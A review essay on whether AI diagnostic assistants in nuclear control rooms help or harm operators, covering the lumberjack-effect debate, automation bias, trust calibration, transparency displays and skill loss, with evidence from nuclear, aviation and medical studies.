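Wickens and colleagues argue that the relief-valve experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their main objection is that a valve in the plant failed, while the procedure software worked as designed. Testing the effect would have required removing the software without warning or making it recommend a wrong step. They add that better software might well help a crew deal with a failed valve, so it is not surprising that the software did no harm.

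Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this definition of failure is too narrow. Real automation depends on sensors, equipment and other software, and it often has problems because one of these has failed. In their experiment, the software became unable to help as soon as the valve stuck.

Both arguments have some merit, but the objection seems stronger for an assistant that gives advice. When software stops at a step, the crew has a visible reason to investigate, whereas a wrong diagnosis presented with no sign of trouble gives them a reason not to. The experiment provides some evidence about software that stops, but almost none about software that gives a wrong diagnosis.

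The two sides also disagree about the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator could also give good ratings from general knowledge of the plant. More automated procedures may have improved the scores by repeatedly drawing attention to the same readings, though the experiment didn't test this.

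Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of situation awareness is fully validated for this kind of work, and that the stuck-valve fault kept recurring, so operators had to keep the relevant readings in mind. They add that the meta-analysis itself accepted indirect measures, including errors. They are right to criticize this double standard, but their point weakens the evidence on both sides.

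Wickens and colleagues also think the operators' own ratings deserved more weight, because the ratings addressed the disputed effect directly. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that operators may dislike software because it is new. Novelty could explain a general dislike, but when operators feel they have lost touch with the plant, that may be an early sign of a problem that a study of eight crews was too small to detect in their performance.

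The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the whole trade-off, in which people do better while the automation works and worse when it fails.

### What could explain the difference?

Low statistical power explains some of the failures to find a difference. With eight crews, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.15 times its standard deviation across crews. If that standard deviation is four minutes for response time, the true average difference would have to be at least about 4.6 minutes to give the study that chance. A two-minute delay would usually go undetected, although it could be serious in an accident.

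Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original test may have been weak and added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They calculated a 94% chance of detecting an effect in the larger dataset, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This makes a large effect less likely. But the 94% figure depends on the effect size they assumed, and the extra data can't show what would have happened with wrong advice.

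Plants could obtain larger samples from training that crews already do. The NRC's SACADA database records training scenarios with licensed operators. If crews had an assistant in some of these sessions, the records could provide many more runs than a research laboratory can, though the plants would have to introduce faults in the assistant deliberately.

Expertise is another plausible explanation. A student who has just learned a simulated task may have little other knowledge to rely on when the software stops, whereas a licensed operator knows the plant and has practised without the software. The meta-analysis found no sign that experience reduced the trade-off, but three experiments with experts are too few to rule out such an effect. Any protection from expertise could also weaken if operators came to do most of their work with the assistant.

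Teamwork should help too, because one operator may notice what another has missed. But if the French result is reliable, teamwork can't be the whole explanation, since those participants worked alone and also showed no effect when something failed.

Laboratory tasks are simpler than running a plant. In many experiments, the automation fails suddenly and for no visible reason, whereas a failure in a plant usually leaves traces in other readings that a skilled operator can use. Results from realistic settings are less consistent than those from the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning compared their experiments with four from aviation and drone control. Of the five experiments in the combined group that measured routine performance, two found that it improved with more automation, two found no difference and one found that it got worse.

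It is also hard to measure how automated a real task is. In a 1998 Halden experiment, specialists classified six scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of which automatic devices had acted, how often and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios. Designers can't make much use of a prediction about "more automation" if people can't agree which of two tasks is more automated.

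Repetition may also matter, because people often miss the first failure of an automated system and then become more alert. The Halden crews met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, so after the first they had reason to expect another. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the crews still varied widely in whether and when they shut the backup valve, so not all of them had learned the solution. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence of how a crew would respond if its assistant failed for the first time after a year of good advice.

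Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work, which seems right. But one experiment in which the assistant never failed or made a mistake can't support their stronger claim, that the lumberjack effect has little to offer the designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the question is still open.

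To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give licensed crews in a full-scope simulator an assistant that is usually right, then make it err without warning. Such an experiment is feasible. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* alone covers three studies with licensed crews in such simulators, on how clearly displays show what the automation is doing.

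Routine results can't replace that test, because a good average can hide a rare but serious delay. Suppose crews isolate a ruptured steam generator in 16 minutes without an assistant and in 13 with one, but take 36 minutes in the 1% of cases when the assistant's diagnosis is wrong. The average with the assistant is 13.2 minutes, but if the time limit is 20 minutes, crews exceed it every time the diagnosis is wrong.

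| Study | Participants and task | Main result | Did it test incorrect advice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure-selection aid, as summarised by Abbas and colleagues | 32 graduate students, nuclear | 25% fewer errors and 25% faster decisions | None mentioned in the summary |
| Abbas and colleagues | 47 participants, chemical plant | Faster recovery, lower situation awareness | No, the advice counted as optimal |
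| EDF experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning | About six people, mostly engineers, nuclear | More efficient routine work, no other effect | Unclear, the slides don't specify what failed |
| Relief-valve experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning | Eight licensed crews, nuclear | Higher situation awareness, no effect on performance or workload | No, a plant valve failed |
| Start-up experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning | Operators at Halden, nuclear | No sign of the expected loss of performance | No, plant systems failed |
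| Meta-analysis, Wickens and colleagues | 18 experiments, mostly students, none with licensed nuclear operators | Better routine work, worse performance after a breakdown | In some experiments, counted under situation awareness |

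## Why do operators accept wrong advice, and what prevents it?

Researchers from the Halden project have tested on a small scale how people respond when control-room software makes a mistake and gives no sign of trouble. The test, described in Bye (2020), *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles*, used a computer-based procedure in the style of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. The software checked each step against plant data and showed a green tick if the plant met the condition or a red cross if it didn't. When the researchers made it show wrong marks, the participants identified the false red crosses but not the false green ticks.

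A red cross interrupts the procedure and gives the operator a reason to look for the cause, whereas a green tick lets the operator carry on. The participants in the original test were non-licensed operators at a training centre. In a follow-up on a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and the problem didn't appear. Bye points out that the plant's rules of conduct call for working this way and that its crews train in it. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes what seems to be the original test as a pilot study from 2016. It isn't clear what protected the plant's crew, because Bye gives no error counts and the two groups probably differed in experience as well as in their habits.

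### Silence and bad advice

Accepting a false green tick is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias can lead to omission errors, where the operator does nothing because the assistant gave no warning, and commission errors, where the operator follows wrong advice.

If a relief valve sticks open while its signal reads closed, as in the Halden study of 14 crews, an assistant that relies on the signal will give no warning. A crew that takes the lack of a warning to mean nothing is wrong, and so leaves the backup valve open, makes an omission error. If the assistant instead diagnoses a leak in another pipe and the crew isolates that pipe, the crew makes a commission error.

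Omission errors, in which operators miss a fault because the assistant didn't report it, are harder to guard against than a wrong diagnosis, which the crew can compare with the instruments. When the assistant reports nothing, the plant may be healthy, the assistant may be unable to detect the fault, or it may have stopped working. A display could list the faults the assistant can detect, but few operators would have time to read it during an alarm flood.

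*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) is about how regulators might use AI to review safety documents, but it draws on research on automation bias from aviation and medicine, much of which concerns faster decisions. In realistic flight simulators, pilots followed recommendations that contradicted both their own earlier assessments and other evidence in the cockpit. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they wouldn't. Asking operators whether they would check an assistant's advice is therefore a poor substitute for watching them use the assistant.

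### Why people stop checking

Operators may accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A control-room operator may have to open several screens to check one valve, so operators will probably check an assistant's advice more carefully if it shows the relevant readings beside it.

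Checking advice seems less worthwhile when the assistant has been reliable. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a proper check takes two minutes, operators spend 200 minutes checking for every error they find. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports that some theorists consider it adaptive to check a reliable machine less. But a trained model's errors may be concentrated in unfamiliar events, which might come only after months of good advice.

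In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25% and adopted the AI's wrong one. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The finding rests on simple averages from a small set of cases. Control-room crews might be affected more, because they may not have time to form their own judgement before the advice appears.

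Working in a crew doesn't necessarily prevent operators from accepting wrong advice, since each person can assume that somebody else has checked it. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. In the same line of research, people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, but merely complying with a procedure didn't protect against them as well.

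Good teamwork still seems to matter when the event is difficult. In a Halden study that Bye summarises, crews with higher ratings for shared thinking diagnosed a complex accident faster, with a correlation of −0.60 between rating and time. In a typical version of the accident, the correlation was about zero. The correlation in the complex version doesn't prove that teamwork made crews faster, because skilled operators may be better at both teamwork and diagnosis.

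### How often it happens

Medicine has the most measurements of how often people accept wrong advice. Stein reports that in several controlled studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. If those cases include ones where the advice was right, these rates understate how often wrong advice misleads clinicians. When researchers deliberately gave junior doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

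Studies that use people with no stake in the task may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine experiments that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four experiments that found no automation bias had experts doing a task from their own work, and three others with such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. These counts are approximate, because the survey's breakdown of the positive studies adds up to ten. Licensed crews should therefore do better than most laboratory participants, but weaker evidence of bias in small groups of experts doesn't show that they are immune.

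### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. An operator who distrusts an assistant may still follow it because there's no time to do anything else, and one who trusts it completely may still check every step because the plant requires it. Bye (2026) notes that users can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

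Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator relies on a system and how reliable it is. A single reliability figure isn't enough to calibrate trust, because an assistant could be right 99% of the time about pumps but only 60% about sensors. An operator who knew only the average, and relied on the assistant equally for both, would trust it too little on pumps and too much on sensors.

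Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers to identify what influences trust in language models at nuclear plants. They classified 21 papers under trustworthiness, nine under the system's performance, five under the operator's skill and six under perceived risk. They also use an established division of trust into a person's general tendency to trust machines, the effect of the present situation, and what the person has learned from using a particular system. Designers have the most control over the last of these, which they can influence through training and the assistant's behavior.

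Yamani and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis which found that people trusted AI more when it performed well, but that its apparent personality, human-likeness and reputation also predicted trust. A company could therefore make an assistant more trusted by giving it a friendlier voice, without improving its diagnoses. Yamani and colleagues suggest communicating the AI's performance clearly to gain users' trust. But they also support calibrating trust, and to do that, clear communication should sometimes reduce it, for instance for types of fault the assistant often misdiagnoses.

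In some studies, people relied on automation more when the stakes were high, while in others they used it less or spent longer checking it. Yamani and colleagues say researchers have yet to study how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models. Their group has begun experiments on whether colour-coding a language model's answers changes users' trust, behaviour and eye movements.

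Studies of trust need records of what operators do, not just questionnaires. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) combined the two in a study of power-grid control. A neural network recommended ways to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment failed. After each trial, the participant rated the system on reliability, competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. The researchers also logged how long each solution took, how much it changed the grid, and by how much equipment still exceeded its limits. An operator who rated the system highly while limits were being exceeded would be showing misplaced trust. So far the insights come from only one pilot participant, so the study offers a way to measure over-reliance in a control room but no estimate of how common it is.

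### An assistant that helps in familiar events and harms in rare ones

Suppose a crew has to choose the right response to an event. Let p be the chance that the assistant's advice is right, c the chance that the crew follows wrong advice, and u the chance that it accepts right advice. For simplicity, assume that a crew that rejects wrong advice always decides correctly, and that a crew that rejects right advice always makes an error. The error rate is then

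(1 − p)c + p(1 − u)

The term (1 − p)c comes from following wrong advice, and p(1 − u) comes from rejecting right advice. In this invented example, operators follow wrong advice 60% of the time (c = 0.6) and right advice 98% of the time (u = 0.98) in both kinds of event.

| | Familiar event | Rare event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the advice is right | 95% | 50% |
| Errors from following wrong advice | 3.0% | 30.0% |
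| Errors from rejecting right advice | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Error rate with the assistant | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Error rate without it | 10% | 25% |

The assistant halves the error rate in familiar events but raises it in rare ones. It would help in rare events only if its advice were right more than about 60% of the time, or if the crew followed less than 48% of its wrong advice.

If one event in 100 is rare, the overall error rate still falls from about 10% to about 5%. In 1,000 events, the assistant prevents about 50 errors in familiar events and adds 0.6 of an error in rare ones. It therefore does more good than harm unless an error in a rare event is at least 84 times as serious as one in a familiar event. That is quite possible in a nuclear plant, where one error might lose a day's electricity and another might contribute to core damage.

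The assumptions favour the assistant in rare events, because a crew that rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer and may fail. If crews err as often after rejecting advice, right or wrong, as they do without an assistant, the estimated error rate with the assistant rises to about 35% in rare events and falls to about 3.4% in familiar ones. But crews might be more suspicious when an event looks strange, which would lower c just when it matters. Nobody appears to have measured c and u for licensed crews using a diagnostic assistant.

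### Does it help to show the assistant's reasoning?

An obvious remedy is transparency: a display that shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers in some other fields use the word in almost the opposite sense, for technology so smooth that the user doesn't notice it. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency and warn against confusing them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers intended one automatic flight-control function to work without the pilots noticing. According to Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, the function worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

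In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments on seeing-into transparency with licensed crews on a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two of them, displays revealed the workings of component-level automation, including controllers, protections, and interlocks, which block an action when conditions aren't met. Crews performed better with these displays. In the third experiment, automation carried out procedure steps and its own displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear.

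One possible explanation is that operators use component displays to find out simple things, such as why a valve won't open, whereas with a display of procedure automation they have to follow another agent's plan while also watching the plant. The experiments can't confirm this, but an assistant that recommends or carries out procedures resembles the automation in the third experiment more than it resembles an interlock. All three experiments used automation that acted on the plant, so they also provide little evidence about whether crews reject wrong advice.

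Gegoff and colleagues tested advice directly, though with 193 students and members of the public. In each of 120 missions, participants had 60 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program recommended one, and participants also had to judge whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate. The program was reliable 90% of the time for half the participants and 65% of the time for the others. All participants saw how the program scored each vehicle, and the high-transparency groups also saw how it adjusted the scores for hazards such as thunderstorms.

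The extra information led to faster and more accurate decisions, with a lower workload. Participants who had it no longer rejected more good advice from the less reliable program, but they were no less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable one. This fits the idea that people who have stopped checking don't look at the explanation either. The participants received feedback after every mission, so they had a better chance to calibrate their trust than a crew that might not learn for hours whether a diagnosis was right. At 90% reliability, each participant saw at most about 12 unreliable recommendations.

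Outside the nuclear industry, a meta-analysis summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but made people more dependent on the automation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with advice. In their study, letting participants choose how much information to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

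In a large American experiment that Stein describes, explanations did little to help clinicians when the AI's advice was bad. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model's explanations may likewise do little to protect a control-room crew from a false diagnosis.

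The theory behind many transparent displays is also less well supported than its popularity suggests. Much of the research uses a model with three levels: the automation's goals, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers had turned these levels into displays inconsistently, and that the displays often had weak or no effects on workload and situation awareness. A plant therefore can't assume that a display with all three levels will protect its crew.

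### Keeping a separate judgement

The crew could form its own judgement before seeing the advice. For example, the assistant could hide its diagnosis until the supervisor has entered one. This would prevent the advice from shaping the supervisor's initial diagnosis and make any disagreement visible.

In the pathology experiment, the experts judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, and they rarely changed their minds. They switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of the 560 assessments. But 38 of those changes were for the worse and 29 for the better, so the advice did slightly more harm than good even though the experts had judged first. Because these figures come only from people who judged first, we can't tell from them whether the experts would have followed more bad advice if they had seen it immediately. In a control room, judging first would suit a slow leak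 better than an event that needs action within a minute. It also wouldn't prevent omission errors unless the crew regularly assessed the plant without being prompted.

Another option is to show the raw data beside the advice. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* (Salamon, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which novices used a sonar plot to point towards a ship. Some also had a virtual-reality display that wrapped the plot around them, which made them faster and more accurate. When the researchers removed this aid, the group showed signs of over-reliance, but members who had also used the original plot did not. Participants chose where to look, so those who used both displays may simply have been more careful. The aid also never gave wrong information. The result supports keeping the plant's instruments in view, but it is only weak evidence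 that doing so would help operators notice a false diagnosis.

Evidence that showing uncertainty helps operators is weaker than one might expect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that explaining the advice helped novices use it correctly, but showing the automation's confidence did not. A confidence figure can help only if it falls when the assistant is likely to be wrong. If the assistant shows 95% confidence in its advice about an event unlike anything in its training data, the crew would be better off without the figure.

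The most relevant evidence supports independent checks, because the plant crew that checked everything didn't miss the false green ticks. But checking everything takes time, and Bye asks how it affects workload. He cites Korean research in which confirming the steps of a computer-based procedure increased the supervisor's workload. A plant could limit the extra work by requiring a full check only where a false tick would be dangerous, such as before stopping emergency cooling. In the rare event in the example above, a check that halved the share of wrong advice that crews follow would cut the error rate from 31% to 16%.

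The shift technical advisor might be suited to this checking. In a study with Swedish operators, an advisor helped in certain circumstances but didn't improve the crew's general performance. Bye suggests that the supervisor gave the advisor tasks and the advisor became another member of the team. The researchers also observed that advisors had a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room. If that result holds, the advisor should probably form a diagnosis without seeing the assistant's, because otherwise both could make the same mistake.

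### Training with failures

Aviation research suggests that people learn more from experiencing automation failures in training than from hearing that failures are possible. Stein reports that such training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. To show what can happen without it, he describes how American Patriot missile crews killed three people in the Iraq war in 2003 by shooting down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats. A later analysis blamed both unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on checking its classifications independently.

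Training for nuclear crews should include wrong diagnoses and missing warnings as well as blank screens. Skraaning lists many less visible failures, such as automation that hides a faulty component or operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Halden has set up small experiments in which individual operators face such failures on a simulated small reactor, partly to learn what helps them cope.

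Bye raises what he calls a "wild idea", that an assistant in the control room could mix good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert. This could lead to more errors. If planted errors lowered p from 95% to 90% in familiar events, crews would have to cut the share of wrong advice they follow from 60% to about 31% to keep the error rate the same. The software could reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it, but this would still take the crew's attention away from the plant. A training simulator seems a much better place to plant errors.

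### Withholding doubtful advice

An assistant could also withhold its diagnosis when its confidence is low. No experiment with control-room crews appears to have tested this, but the example shows what would make it work. In 100 rare events, the assistant is right in 50 and wrong in the other 50. Suppose it withholds 40 of the wrong diagnoses and 20 of the right ones, and the crew's error rate in those 60 events is 25%, the same as without an assistant.

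| In 100 rare events | Errors after advice | Errors without advice | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant always advises | 31.0 | 0 | 31.0 |
| Assistant withholds 40 wrong and 20 right diagnoses | 6.6 | 15.0 | 21.6 |
| Assistant withholds 30 of each | 12.4 | 15.0 | 27.4 |
| No assistant | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Withholding low-confidence advice makes the assistant useful in rare events if its confidence reasonably predicts whether it is right. If confidence does not predict this at all, as in the third row, the crew does better than with constant advice but worse than with no assistant. These figures also assume that the crew knows when the assistant has no diagnosis. If the display stayed empty, some operators would assume nothing was wrong, and omission errors would replace commission errors.

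### Rejecting good advice

Crews can also rely on an assistant too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public received advice from an AI. Wrong advice misled the public 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9% of the time. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than following wrong advice. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but weren't similarly willing to accept correct advice. The experiment didn't test omission errors, so it can't show that under-reliance is the bigger problem overall.

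False alarms are a likely cause of under-reliance in a control room. The diagnostic model that KAERI tested would report a fault in about one of every 63 checks of a healthy plant. If a real fault were present in one check out of 1,000, and the model caught every one, about 16 of every 17 alarms would still be false. It would be reasonable for an operator to learn to ignore them. The assistant needs to become more reliable or check a suspected fault for longer before it raises an alarm. Training operators or giving them better explanations wouldn't solve the problem.

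Remedies for over-reliance can make under-reliance worse. In the familiar event of the example, right advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice, so a small drop in acceptance of right advice can cancel out a large drop in acceptance of wrong advice. Training that halved the share of wrong advice that crews follow, from 60% to 30%, would bring no net benefit if it also lowered their acceptance of right advice from 98% to about 96.4%. The formula exaggerates this harm, since a crew that rejects right advice may still find the right answer by itself. But a trial that gave crews only wrong advice would not detect the harm, so a course that had only taught operators to reject advice could look effective.

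## Do operators lose skills when an assistant does the work?

To reject wrong advice, an operator must be able to work out what is happening in the plant without the assistant. That takes practice, and an assistant that does the diagnosis removes some of it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, including taking over when the automation can't handle a situation. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

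Her argument is mainly about machines that act, whereas many assistants only advise. But she also thought that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". She wondered, too, whether a display that is very easy to understand might teach operators less about the plant, because they no longer have to think about it.

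### Decay, failure to learn and loss of confidence

Deskilling can mean that operators never acquire a skill or that they lose one they have learned. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the process is responding oddly because of a fault or because of their own clumsy correction.

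New operators may never learn the skill. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they forget much of what they only hear in a classroom. She worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. If she is right, an assistant will look safest in its first years, while its users still remember working without it.

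Operators can also lose the confidence to act. Bainbridge notes that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. An operator without that confidence might wait for the assistant's diagnosis even after finding the fault. A refresher course may be enough to restore a decayed skill, but a new operator needs the practice that builds the skill in the first place, and a hesitant one needs to succeed without help.

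An assistant could affect at least four control-room skills.

| Skill | What the assistant might take over | How a loss might appear in a simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | Combining several signs into a likely cause | The crew waits for the assistant or considers only one cause |
| Manual control | Choosing or making valve movements | The water level swings around its target |
| Using paper procedures | Finding the procedure, checking conditions and keeping the place | The crew misses a step after the screen fails |
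| Challenging a colleague | Answering questions that operators used to ask each other | Nobody questions a supervisor's wrong instruction |

Advice mostly threatens diagnosis, while manual control is at risk only if the software also chooses or makes the movements.

There is little evidence of how quickly nuclear operators lose skills. Morrow and Hughes Green expect skill retention to be a challenge in advanced reactors, where operators will rarely perform some critical actions by hand, but they give no long-term measurements. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored a plant will be able to intervene, and leaves the question open. The Halden experiments on automation compared crews' performance over a few scenarios, so they couldn't detect a decline over years. Studies of pilots and doctors have measured skill loss more directly.

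### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation.

Most pilots could still fly well by hand, even though few practised without any automatic guidance. They stayed within the limits for most course, speed and altitude assignments. The abandoned landing was harder, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

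The pilots had more serious problems with the mental work. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by more than 300 feet, and the average error in those five cases was 4,686 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced false readings to see whether the pilots would notice by comparing instruments. The pilots had difficulty recognising these failures.

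These results fit a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. Diagnosing a reactor fault is more like those mental tasks than like steering an aircraft. A plant that checked only whether its operators could still work the controls might therefore miss a more important decline in their ability to diagnose faults.

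The pilots' habits may explain part of the pattern. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay in practice, but none practised the older method of navigation. They also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when flying by hand without automatic guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using the automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks without it.

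Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost or show that inattention caused the loss. The other pilot in the cockpit was working for the researchers and, unlike a real colleague, didn't point out problems.

### Endoscopists

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others.

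The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. During the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations *with* the AI, which was also below their earlier rate without it. A loss of unaided skill can't easily explain that, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres carried out almost twice as many of the study's examinations in the later period as in the earlier one. The doctors also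 averaged 27.6 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting change in how often doctors detected at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped.

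| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the 95% interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

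The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but the adjusted results show no lasting improvement, even though the doctors had gained more than a year of experience. They might have stopped improving anyway, or the AI might have slowed their learning. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group that trained without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect may fade once people work without the aid again. That would be of limited help to control-room crews, who would normally use the assistant and have to manage without it at short notice.

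Evidence from medicine is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### What simulator training changes

Nuclear operators have a safeguard that the endoscopists in these studies lacked. To renew a licence, an American operator must complete an NRC-approved requalification programme and pass its examinations and annual operating tests (eCFR). The programme can last no more than 24 months, according to Chan Robles' copy of the rule, *10 C.F.R. Subpart F*. The requirements for simulator training and testing date from May 1987 (Federal Register, 1994).

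Operators already learn to handle most serious accidents in a simulator, because they may never face one on shift. An assistant in the control room can't reduce that practice, but it could weaken skills that operators develop during ordinary work, such as noticing an unusual reading or keeping track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over.

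Crews also rarely practise any particular event in the simulator. Suppose a crew completes 60 scenarios in a two-year programme that covers 50 kinds of event. Each kind comes up about once every 20 months. If the crew uses the assistant in three quarters of the scenarios, it will practise each kind without help only about once every 80 months, or almost seven years. This exaggerates the problem, because many events call for the same skills, but it shows how easily assisted practice could replace unaided practice.

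Training also has to cover the right conditions. In 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic after the automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. The accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to provide intelligence. She recommended teaching general strategies and giving operators problems that the trainer understands but they don't.

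### Drills, manual tasks and tests

The most direct way to counter skill loss is to run some simulator scenarios without the assistant. These drills should include diagnosis as well as the actions that follow it, since the pilots had more trouble with mental work. They would also let new operators learn the skill and build confidence. The main drawback is that they take up simulator time, which is already scarce.

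Scenarios in which the assistant misses a fault or names the wrong one train a different skill, because the crew first has to notice the error. Casner and colleagues silently disabled a warning and made one instrument disagree with the others, and trainers could do the same. A crew that performs well in an announced drill may still fail this test, so a plant needs both kinds of exercise.

Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Rotating this work would stop one person from getting all the practice. However, controlling a real reactor by hand would create extra chances for a mistake. It would be safer for operators to practise only the reasoning. For example, one operator per shift could predict how a planned power change will affect the water levels before looking at the assistant's forecast. The plant would probably have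 to schedule this exercise, because the pilots whose practice was voluntary neglected navigation.

Requalification standards can require operators to practise without the assistant, but the current ones don't necessarily do so. Operators must work a minimum number of shifts per quarter, but they could spend most of that time watching an assistant. A training simulator has to match its plant, so it would probably include the assistant. An operator could then pass the annual test with the assistant's help unless the examiner switched it off.

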